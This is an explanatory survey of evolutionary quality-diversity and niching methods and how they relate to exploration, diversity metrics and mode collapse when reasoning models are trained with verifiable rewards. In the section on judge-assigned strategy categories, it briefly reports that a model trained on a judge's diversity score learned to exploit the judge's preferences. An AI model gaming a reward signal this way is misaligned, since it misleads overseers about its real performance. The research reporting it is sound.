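# Quality-diversity and niching methods from evolutionary search, and what they show about exploration in reasoning models

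## How evolutionary algorithms and reasoning models search

Niching and quality-diversity methods come from evolutionary computation, which solves problems by imitating natural selection. Ordinary selection can leave a search with near-copies of a single solution, so these methods change the selection rules to keep several different kinds of good solution. Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in text before they answer. Evolutionary algorithms and reasoning models are built very differently, so comparing them requires some care about which parts correspond.

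### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and improves it over rounds called generations. In each generation, it scores every candidate with a fitness function and selects some as parents, favoring those with high scores. It then varies the parents to make new candidates, which replace some or all of the old population.

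Take a van that can carry 10 kilograms, and five parcels. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, B weighs 5 kg and is worth 7, C weighs 4 kg and is worth 6, D weighs 3 kg and is worth 4, and E weighs 2 kg and is worth 3. A string of five digits describes a load, with a 1 for each parcel on board, so that 10001 means A and E. The fitness of a load is its total value, or zero if it is too heavy. Suppose the first population, which is usually random, has four members:

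| Candidate | Parcels | Weight (kg) | Fitness | Chance at each draw of a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10001 | A, E | 8 | 12 | 33% |
| 01010 | B, D | 8 | 11 | 31% |
| 00101 | C, E | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 00010 | D | 3 | 4 | 11% |

The last column uses one common selection rule, which makes a candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its fitness. Suppose four draws give 01010 twice and 10001 and 00101 once each. Recombination, or crossover, cuts two parents at the same place and swaps their ends. Cutting 01010 and 10001 after the third digit gives 01001 (fitness 10) and 10010 (fitness 13). Cutting 01010 and 00101 after the fourth gives 01011 (fitness 14) and 00100 (fitness 6). Mutation then makes small random changes. In this example it flips one digit, turning 00100 into 01100 (fitness 13). If the algorithm keeps the best four of the eight parents and offspring, the new population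 is 01011, 10010, 01100 and 10001, and mean fitness rises from 9 to 13.

The best load, A and C, weighs exactly 10 kg and is worth 15, but it is not yet in the population. The next generation could produce it by cutting 10010 and 01100 after the second digit. Whether this happens depends on selection pressure, the strength of the preference for fitter candidates. Under very strong pressure, copies of 01011 would take over the population. No cut could then produce the best load, and mutation would have to flip all five digits of 01011 to reach it. This loss of variety before a search has found the best solutions is called premature convergence.

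### How a reasoning model searches when it answers

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore lead to many different answers, and the model defines a probability distribution over complete solutions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this distribution the policy.

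The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a typical arrangement in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used a template that tells the model to write its reasoning first and its final answer second, each between its own pair of markers. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per attempt early in training and twice that later, so the reasoning can be very long. One complete attempt, including both reasoning and answer, is called a rollout.

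The simplest way to search with such a model is to ask it again. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the success of repeated sampling into two parts. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, and precision is the ability to find that attempt among the others. The standard measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

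pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of succeeding, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 99.4%. In practice p is unknown, so Brown and colleagues draw N attempts per problem, where N is larger than k, and count the correct ones. From that count they compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N would include at least one correct attempt, then average this chance over problems.

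That average can differ between models with the same single-attempt accuracy. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while the second model's is still 50%. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as the natural test of whether a model has a capability at all, rather than whether it will show it in a single attempt.

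Coverage is of little use if the user cannot tell which attempt is right. For computer programs and formal proofs, an exact verifier, such as a set of test cases or a proof checker, can often select the right attempt automatically. For other tasks, a second model trained to predict quality can score N attempts, and the user takes the one with the highest score ("best-of-N"). Majority voting needs no scorer and returns the most common final answer, on the assumption that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while errors lead to many different ones.

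Iterative refinement returns an attempt to the model with a request to check and improve it. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) classify such methods as sequential and repeated sampling as parallel. Their own method, a hybrid, keeps a population of N candidate solutions, forms N random subsets of K candidates each, and prompts the model with each subset to write one improved solution. The N results become the next population. In one experiment they set N to 16 and K to 4. With K = 1, the method is plain self-refinement. The formula above does not apply to refinement or hybrids, because later attempts depend on earlier ones.

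### How training turns a group of rollouts into an update

Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning changes the model. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that outputs that received a high reward become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on a verifier's check of the solution, whereas older methods relied on human preferences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual form of this reward as zero for every token until the last, which receives one score for the whole response. A rollout of thirty thousand tokens may therefore receive a single 1 or 0, with no indication of which step led to that score.

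A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each outcome with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares the rollouts with one another. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same question, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives rollout i the advantage

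Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. To limit the change, the training objective stops rewarding a shift in probability once it passes a set ratio, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

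*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score 64 outputs per question. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without prior training on worked examples, DeepSeek replaced the learned scorer with rules that check the final answer and the format. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. If a verifier returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the others has −0.26.

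Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for part of that difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this division enlarges the advantages on questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. When all sixteen rollouts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

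### Two ways to draw the analogy

Researchers compare evolution with reasoning models in two different places, and the population is a different thing in each.

| Evolutionary algorithm | Test-time search | Training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Candidate answers to one question | The model's probability distribution over solutions |
| Fitness | A verifier's score, a vote, or the model's own comparison | The verifier's reward |
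| Selection | Choosing which candidates enter the next prompt, or which to return | Making some solutions more probable and others less |
| Mutation and recombination | The model, writing a new candidate from old ones | Chance in the sampling of rollouts |
| Generation | One round of prompting | One update of the weights |
| What is left at the end | An answer | A changed model |

*Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time methods by their population size, their number of generations, the prompts that act as evolutionary operators, and the rule that picks the final answer. In these terms, repeated sampling with a selector has many candidates but no further generations, while self-refinement has a population of one and many generations. The paper's own method uses 16 candidates and up to 16 generations, and in each generation it shows the model the whole population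 and asks for a new solution. Other systems score candidates separately. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates, recombines and refines answers wherever a program can evaluate them. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as improving populations of programs through mutation, crossover and selection. The operator in such systems is often just a request to the model, and *EvoX* (2026) defines it as the kind of modification that the prompt asks for.

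This first analogy is weakest for mutation. Flipping a digit takes no account of the problem, whereas a language model has the question and the earlier attempts in its input, and its output may correct an error in one of them, copy one, or be unrelated to all of them. The analogy is also weak for selection. Zhang and colleagues define fitness as a check of whether a solution is correct, but their method doesn't check correctness as it runs. The model compares candidates implicitly as it writes, and a majority vote decides the answer. Voting treats the number of copies as evidence of quality, whereas in the parcel example a candidate multiplies because its measured fitness is high. Repeated sampling has no inheritance, so it resembles only the first generation of an evolutionary algorithm.

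For training, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, state the analogy outright: a prompt together with an output is a member of a population, and an update re-weights that population. They write ω for the probability of such a pair after the update divided by its probability before, and s for the amount of some trait in it. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

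ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where E is the average over the old population. This is the Price equation, which George Price developed in evolutionary biology to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. The first term is selection. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates 40% of the time, and an update multiplies the probability of those solutions by 1.1 on average. The covariance is 0.04 and the share rises to 44%. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself, as when offspring differ from their parents. It is zero for anything a reader can find in the text, because a given solution uses coordinates whichever version of the model produced it. It can matter for traits measured in the network's internal activity, since training may change how the network represents the same text. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026)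 takes a related approach, with a formal account of the training pressures that make some traits more common.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) draws on work dating back to the 1990s in which reinforcement learning over a fixed set of actions approximates replicator dynamics, a model of evolution. In this model, each type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's mean fitness. The numerator of the GRPO advantage has the same form, with the group of rollouts in place of the population.

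This second analogy is limited by its assumption of "a fixed set of actions", where each answer has a separate score that training can adjust alone. In a language model, every solution depends on the same weights, so an update that favours one solution also changes the probabilities of others, including some that no rollout contained and some that answer other questions. In the parcel example, by contrast, copying 01011 doesn't alter 10010. Extinction also works differently. A string that disappears from a small population is gone until variation happens to recreate it, while a language model normally gives even a very unlikely solution some probability above zero. Such a solution can still be lost in practice, since at p = 0.00001 a thousand attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing it.

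A separate line of work, which includes *Beyond the Best Guess*, uses evolution strategies to tune the model's weights. Each individual is an altered version of those weights, so neither analogy applies.

The two analogies are connected in practice, because every candidate at test time is sampled from the distribution that training produced. Evolutionary computation has developed several ways to keep a population varied while selection acts on it. The question is how well these methods work for reasoning models, in training and at test time, and whether they can keep a safe solution available when the search favours a higher-scoring one.

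## What makes two solutions different

Keeping a population varied requires a rule for when two candidates count as the same. Researchers use several such rules, which give different results even on simple cases.

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. One solution applies the quadratic formula and writes out each step, another applies the formula but skips straight to x = (5 ± 1)/2, and a third factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3). *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) prints several correct queries in SQL, the standard database language, for finding the rarest element in non-carcinogenic molecules. One joins the table of atoms to the table of molecules and counts, while another uses a nested query to list the non-carcinogenic molecules and then counts only their atoms. Two robots can also reach the same spot in a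 maze by different routes.

### Rules for sameness

The oldest way to tell solutions apart in evolutionary computation is to compare their encodings, or genotypes. For strings of digits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ, so the parcel loads 10001 and 10010 are two apart. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, point out that different genomes may behave alike, a weakness they call genetic aliasing. A robot's genome, for example, encodes a neural network, and many networks steer the same course. They therefore compare solutions by a behaviour descriptor, a short list of features recorded while a candidate runs. One of their descriptors is the robot's final position, which is the same for the two robots above. Another divides the run into five equal periods and records the compass direction the robot faced most often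 in each, which usually differs between the two.

For a language model, the text of a solution corresponds to the encoding. Some measures compare wording directly, for instance by counting the short runs of tokens that two texts share. Embedding distance uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, then measures the angle between the vectors. Researchers also often use token entropy as a sign of variety. It is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, averaged over the positions in a text. This measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, so it doesn't show whether two given solutions are alike.

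Two further rules are meant to distinguish solutions by strategy. A judge, usually a large language model, can read a set of solutions and group them by approach, or a program can determine the category directly from each solution. For example, Moussa and colleagues parse each SQL query into a syntax tree and record features such as joins and nested queries, ignoring superficial details such as table aliases.

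| Rule | Two write-ups of the formula | Formula and factoring | Join and nested query | Two routes to one spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding or wording | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Final result | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Embedding distance | Rewording can make it large | Shared notation can make it small | A matter of degree | Not applicable |
| Judge grouping by strategy | Same | Different | Different | Not used |
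| Program reading structure | Needs steps in a formal notation | Needs steps in a formal notation | Different | Different, if it records direction |

The right rule for telling two solutions apart depends on what the alternatives are for. Someone who only wants the name of the element doesn't need a second query, but a second query is useful to an engineer whose database runs nested queries slowly. A second route is also useful if somebody may block the first.

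Most researchers who compare mathematical solutions are interested in strategy, but they measure differences in wording or embeddings because these are easy to compute. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such measures in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their point of view, such as coordinates against classical geometry. Seventeen people labelled 80 pairs of solutions by this definition, and the team compared the labels with the usual distance measures. The distances were unreliable for two reasons. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, with a median word overlap of 61%. Light rewording, such as writing mx − y + b = 0 for y = mx + b, could also make solutions with the same approach score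 as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

In a larger test, the same team compared sets of four solutions and checked how often each of five measures gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. All five could distinguish sets with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. The error also affects training. After training with a method that rewards varied text, a small model used an average of 1.52 approaches across 16 correct solutions, compared with 1.79 after plain GRPO and 2.30 before training.

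### Formulas for variety

Suppose some rule has sorted the correct solutions to a problem into modes, a mode being a class of correct solutions that count as one. Let P be the chance that a single attempt is correct, and q_c the share of correct attempts that belong to mode c. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give the expected number of different modes among k attempts as

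distinct@k = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P q_c)ᵏ].

Each term is simply pass@k for one mode. Moussa and colleagues estimate the same quantity from n recorded attempts and call it U@k, for unique correct strategies. If c_s of the n attempts are correct and use strategy s, then

U@k = Σ_s [1 − C(n − c_s, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They also report effective diversity, which averages over all pairs of attempts:

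ED = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} r_i r_j (1 − sim(i, j)).

Here r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, computed from the syntax trees. A pair counts only if both attempts are correct, and less similar pairs count for more.

These measures all mix variety with accuracy. To separate the two, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity,

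PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²,

the chance that two randomly chosen correct attempts belong to different modes. Ten correct answers that split 8/1/1 give 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34, and an even three-way split gives 0.67. The quantity 1/(1 − PCMD) is the effective number of modes, meaning the number of equally common modes that would produce the same PCMD.

The table compares three imaginary models on a problem with three modes. Its effective diversity scores use a sim of 1 within a mode and 0 between modes, so the expected value is P² × PCMD.

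| Model | pass@10 | distinct@10 | Effective diversity | PCMD | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% correct, even split | 99.9% | 2.52 | 0.167 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| B: 50% correct, 8/1/1 split | 99.9% | 1.80 | 0.085 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| C: 90% correct, 8/1/1 split | 100.0% | 2.22 | 0.275 | 0.34 | 1.5 |

If training turned model A into model B, pass@10 would not fall. Model C has the same lopsided mix as B, but its higher accuracy raises its distinct@10 above B's and its effective diversity above even A's. Only PCMD and the effective number of modes depend on the mix alone.

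PCMD is undefined for a model that produces no correct answers, and estimating it takes at least two. Computing it from the observed shares gives too low a value when there are few answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues correct for this by counting pairs of separate answers. In the 8/1/1 case, 56 of the 90 ordered pairs match, which gives 0.38. Rare modes have little effect on PCMD, and a second mode with a 1% share raises it only from 0 to 0.02. PCMD also doesn't measure which modes survive training. If a model's correct answers are split evenly between two modes and training replaces one of them with a new mode, PCMD stays at 0.5. Moussa and colleagues cover this case with retention, the fraction of the original model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces, which would be one half in this example.

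### How wide a niche should be

Any rule for telling solutions apart must also set how large a difference counts. In evolutionary computation this is called the niche-radius problem. The niche radius is the distance below which two candidates count as neighbours in the same niche and compete for the same reward. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, describe two difficulties. Choosing the radius requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions are, which is usually part of what the search is meant to discover. Using a single radius for the whole space also assumes that the good solutions are about equally far apart. They call this "the major flaw" of fitness sharing, the method they review.

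One of their test functions has five peaks, at about 0.080, 0.247, 0.451, 0.681 and 0.934. Their radius of 0.1 keeps all five separate. A radius of 0.2 would put the first two peaks into one niche, because they are only 0.167 apart, but would keep the other three separate. If the radius is very small, points on the slopes of one peak count as different from one another, and the population can look varied even when it is clustered around a single solution.

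Many later methods divide the behaviour space into a fixed grid of cells instead. In *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) argue that this also becomes difficult as problems grow. The number of cells rises exponentially with the number of features. Five periods with four possible directions each make 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and ten periods would make over a million. For reasoning models, the same difficulty arises in deciding how different two arguments must be to count as two strategies.

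### Descriptors without hand design

People traditionally design descriptors by hand, which takes insight into each problem. *Discount Model Search* (2026) lets the user supply a dataset of images instead. For their SQL archive, Moussa and colleagues had a second language model describe correct sample queries, condense the descriptions into 24 approach labels and assign one to each new query. A program then refined each label with features from the parsed query. The labels only guide the search; the team measures the outcome with the separate syntax-tree rule, so that collecting more labels does not count as success in itself.

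Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, compare solutions by their effect on the reasoning model instead of by outside categories. They argue that two solutions can have different embeddings and still teach the model the same thing. For each rollout, they compute a vector that summarises how the rollout would change the model's output probabilities. They treat a rollout as redundant if its vector lines up with those of other rollouts, particularly successful ones. The score uses the squared cosine of the angle between vectors, so a rollout that pulls in exactly the opposite direction also counts as redundant. The vector also depends on every token in the solution, so this method might not group the two write-ups of the quadratic formula together.

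### When the descriptor is unrelated to quality

A precise descriptor can still fail to guide a search towards better solutions. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher fitness. Final position in a maze is aligned, because a population that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. A descriptor based on direction is not aligned, because robots can produce all 1,024 combinations of directions without reaching the goal.

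The team compared 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor on three mazes, with 20 runs of each. Fitness was straight-line closeness to the goal. Dead ends near the goal made the mazes deceptive, meaning that following the fitness score leads away from the solution. In the small maze, every method found solutions. In the two large ones, methods that sought variety in direction alone did worse than an ordinary fitness search, and on the hardest maze only one of them found any solutions, two in its 20 runs. Every method that used final position beat the fitness search.

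Pugh and colleagues also measured the quality and variety of each collection of robots with a QD-score, which adds up the best fitness found in each of the 1,024 direction cells. On the hardest maze, searching for new final positions gave a higher QD-score than searching for new directions, even though the score measures variety in direction. The direction-seeking methods probably scored lower because they filled their cells with robots stuck in dead ends.

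Most of the variety that people care about is unaligned with quality in this way. For example, giving a simulated creature more legs does not by itself make it walk better. The same is true of wording in language models, since a model can rephrase a wrong solution forever. The remedy is to drive the search with several descriptors at once, as *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) also proposes. In the paper's maze experiments, one method that combined final position with direction was among the best by QD-score on all three mazes. On the hardest maze, however, it made less progress towards the goal than the best methods that used final position alone.

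### Are a judge's categories arbitrary?

Much of the research on reasoning models uses a language model to decide what counts as a strategy, and sceptics can object that its categories are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues use such a model as a judge to reward rare strategies during training. They tell it to keep its criteria "strictly high-level" but let it choose them separately for each set of solutions. They acknowledge that the judge may group solutions wrongly and that what counts as a strategy depends on the task.

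Human categories are open to the same objection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts human solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategy families. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A solver can add up three cases according to the colour of the leftover cube (280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260), or notice that each tower corresponds to exactly one ordering of all nine cubes. The coders made these two families. The first family also includes generating functions, an algebraic technique, and a solution by inclusion–exclusion, which subtracts the impossible towers from all colourings. Another mathematician could reasonably count four strategies.

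One reply is that people and judges mostly agree. In Yang and colleagues' study, human coders reached a κ of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two AI coders reached 0.81 with each other, and humans checking labels on which both AI coders had agreed reached 0.79. Lee and colleagues' judge matched the human reference on 85% of pairs, while the human labellers matched each other on 80%. But the judge did much worse on hard pairs than on easy ones. It differed from the human labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where those labels agreed. The researchers settled the other 16 pairs themselves, and the 85% figure implies that the judge matched them on just 6, no better than guessing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a similar pattern for machine-made categories of reasoning, with agreement between judges and a human around 0.5 overall and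 0.8 or more for well-defined categories. Judges are therefore fairly dependable when differences are clear, but much less so in borderline cases.

Another reply is to base the categories on something other than the judge. Yang and colleagues took theirs from solutions posted to an online mathematics community, and Hu and colleagues checked their trained model by hand against known human methods on 20 problems. The categories then reflect methods people actually use, but the list may be incomplete. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested produced 50 valid strategies missing from the human set, and in a few cases the models' answers led the coders to revise their families.

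Lee and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a judge from a different company, and all their conclusions held. But a judge that is good enough to measure variety can still fail as a training target. When they used a judge's diversity score as a reward, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

Using a program to classify solutions avoids some of these problems. Its categories take little compute, are identical on every run and can be inspected, but someone still has to choose them, and the solutions must have a formal structure. In one of d'Aliberti and colleagues' tasks, the model writes a short Python function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers, and two functions belong to the same mode if they return the same divisors, however different their code. That rule would count the two SQL queries as one solution, whereas Moussa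 and colleagues' rule counts them as two. The choice of rule can change a result. One of d'Aliberti and colleagues' training methods added about 0.43 modes per eight attempts on the medium-difficulty version of this task. When they counted a divisor and its partner (2 and 9 for the number 18) as the same, the gain shrank to 0.08, and on a harder version it disappeared. With a differently worded prompt, the gains under the coarser rule were at least 0.5 on both versions.

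## Why search narrows too early

Premature convergence has two causes in an evolutionary algorithm. Strong selection lets the current best candidate crowd out everything else, and genetic drift removes candidates by chance even when they are as good as the ones that stay. Both have counterparts in the training of reasoning models. Training also adds a third cause, because the usual gradient update can enlarge the lead one correct solution already has over another.

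### Selection and drift

How fast a leader takes over depends on the selection rule. In a tournament of two, the algorithm draws two members at random and makes the fitter one a parent. If the fittest type has a share x of the population, its share of the parents is 1 − (1 − x)², because another type becomes a parent only when both draws miss the fittest. Leaving aside mutation and chance, a single copy in a population of 100 grows to 72% after seven generations and to more than 99.9% after ten. If a better solution needs material from the other candidates, the search has to find it before then. The fitness-proportional rule in the parcel example works much more slowly. It would increase the ratio of copies of a load worth 14 to copies of a load worth 13 by about 8% per generation.

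Drift can narrow a population even without differences in fitness. After one generation, the parcel example had the loads 01011, 10010, 01100 and 10001, with values of 14, 13, 13 and 12. Only 01100 contains parcel C, which the best load needs. Loads 01100 and 10010 are equally valuable, so they have the same 25% chance of becoming a parent at each of four draws, and each becomes a parent once on average. But there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the four draws picks 01100. If the offspring then replaced their parents, parcel C would be gone and only mutation could bring it back.

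In a finite population, sampling errors accumulate until only one of several equally good alternatives remains. Fernández, Alfonso and Gallard's *Crowding under Diverse Distance Criteria for Niche Formation in Multimodal Optimization* attributes this account of drift to Kenneth De Jong's 1975 dissertation. One of the paper's test functions has five peaks of equal height, so selection favors none of them. A larger population slows the loss but needs more computation. If N equally fit members reproduce at random without mutation, the chance that two randomly chosen members differ in type shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation. A population of 100 loses half its variety in about 69 generations, and a population of 1,000 in about 690.

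### Equal rewards in a softmax policy

A verifier that returns 1 for every correct solution also creates peaks of equal height. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that any policy producing only correct solutions reaches the maximum reward, whether it spreads its probability evenly over them or puts it all on one. The reward doesn't favour narrowing, so any narrowing must come from how training approaches the maximum.

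The simplest model of training gives each mode i its own adjustable parameter zᵢ and turns the parameters into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If mode i earns reward rᵢ and the mean reward is r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ, gradient ascent on the mean reward changes each parameter at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The bracket is the advantage. The factor pᵢ appears because the model produces a common mode more often, so training reinforces it more often. For two modes, log(p₁/p₂) equals z₁ − z₂. If both earn a reward of 1, then

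d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − r̄).

This is positive whenever mode 1 is more common and the model still makes some mistakes. The commoner mode therefore pulls ahead even in expectation, with no sampling noise. Take two correct modes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers with probability 0.6, so that the mean reward is 0.4:

| Option | Probability | Reward | Change in parameter | Probability after one step |
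|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mode 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Correct mode 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.06 | 0.113 |
| Wrong answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 | 0.504 |

Both correct modes gain and accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but the ratio between the modes grows from 3 to 3.4. The later course can be worked out exactly for small steps. With P for accuracy and q for the commoner mode's share of the correct answers, the quantity

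[P / (1 − P)] × q²(1 − q)² / (2q − 1)³

stays constant throughout. When accuracy reaches 90%, the ratio is about 8 to 1, and at 99% it is 24 to 1.

The push weakens as errors disappear because it contains the factor 1 − r̄. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation. With large groups, the factor becomes √((1 − r̄)/r̄), which is 0.10 at 99% accuracy instead of 0.01.

In a genetic algorithm, fitness-proportional selection multiplies each mode's share by its fitness divided by the mean fitness. That factor is the same for both modes here, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 on average. In the softmax model, reinforcement adds to a mode's parameter, which multiplies its probability, so the mode reinforced more often gets the larger multiplier. Before rescaling, the step in the table multiplies mode 1 by 1.20 and mode 2 by only 1.06. Chance eventually removes one of the modes in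 the genetic algorithm, but the rarer one still survives a quarter of the time, whereas in the softmax model the mode that starts ahead wins.

d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse this model for two relatives of GRPO. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward instead, which gives extra weight to successes on hard problems. On any one problem, their average updates point in the same direction and differ only in speed. Recovery also becomes harder as a mode gets rarer. A mode with a probability of 0.1% has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 rollouts, and its average update shrinks with its probability.

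### Accounts that disagree about the mechanism

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, study the end point of training instead of its path. Their objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. The optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each solution by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

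They derive two biases from this. Selection bias arises because training can reward only the correct solutions it has sampled. In eight samples, a solution with probability 0.3 appears at least once 94% of the time, and one with probability 0.1 only 57% of the time. If the rarer solution doesn't appear, it counts as a failure and loses probability. Reinforcement bias means that, when every correct solution is known, each gains probability in proportion to what it already had. These proportional gains keep the ratio between the two solutions at 3 to 1, so PCMD, the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes, doesn't change either. In this model, the loss of variety among correct solutions must therefore come from selection bias.

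Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use the replicator equation, in which a solution's growth rate equals its advantage, without the softmax gradient's extra factor of pᵢ. They find that GRPO preserves the ratios among correct solutions on average, but noise from finite batches makes the ratios drift randomly until only one solution or a small group remains, as in genetic drift. They also find that under STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own correct solutions, the more common solution gains systematically and the model collapses onto it.

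| Account | Ratio of two equally good solutions, starting at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with proportional selection | Constant on average, until chance removes one |
| Softmax gradient | Rises |
| Gai and colleagues, every correct solution known | Constant |
| Gai and colleagues, only sampled solutions rewarded | Tends to rise |
| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, GRPO | Constant on average, until batch noise removes one |
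| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, STaR | Rises |

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that collapse is inevitable as long as training maximises expected reward, even with equal rewards and perfect exploration. This is true of the ordinary softmax gradient but not of the objective itself, because the replicator equation raises the same expected reward without changing the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded solutions. A real language model fits neither idealisation exactly, since all its solutions share weights.

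*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that RLVR amplifies a model's existing preferences. During training, the models' outputs became steadily more probable according to the base model, while solutions sampled from the base model became less probable according to the trained one. Pure drift would also favour the more common solution more often than not, but less consistently.

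When strategies succeed at different rates, ordinary selection also favors the better one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent the optimal policy from putting nearly all its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient, β. Suppose the base model uses two strategies equally often, one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 60%. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy favors the first by exp(0.3/0.05), or about 400 to 1, although the second still solves most of the problems.

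### ModeBench

In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the narrowing directly with a benchmark called ModeBench. Its verifier checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which mode it belongs to, so no judge is needed. The benchmark has five kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level.

| Task | What the model must produce | What counts as one mode | Known modes per problem, easiest level |
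|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices, so that no two neighbours match | A complete colouring | 4–12 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target from given numbers | An expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 2–8 |
| Python factors | A function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The list of divisors returned | 16–1,512 |
| MathIR | A sequence of algebraic operations that isolates x | The sequence of equations passed through | 5 |
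| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 8–40 |

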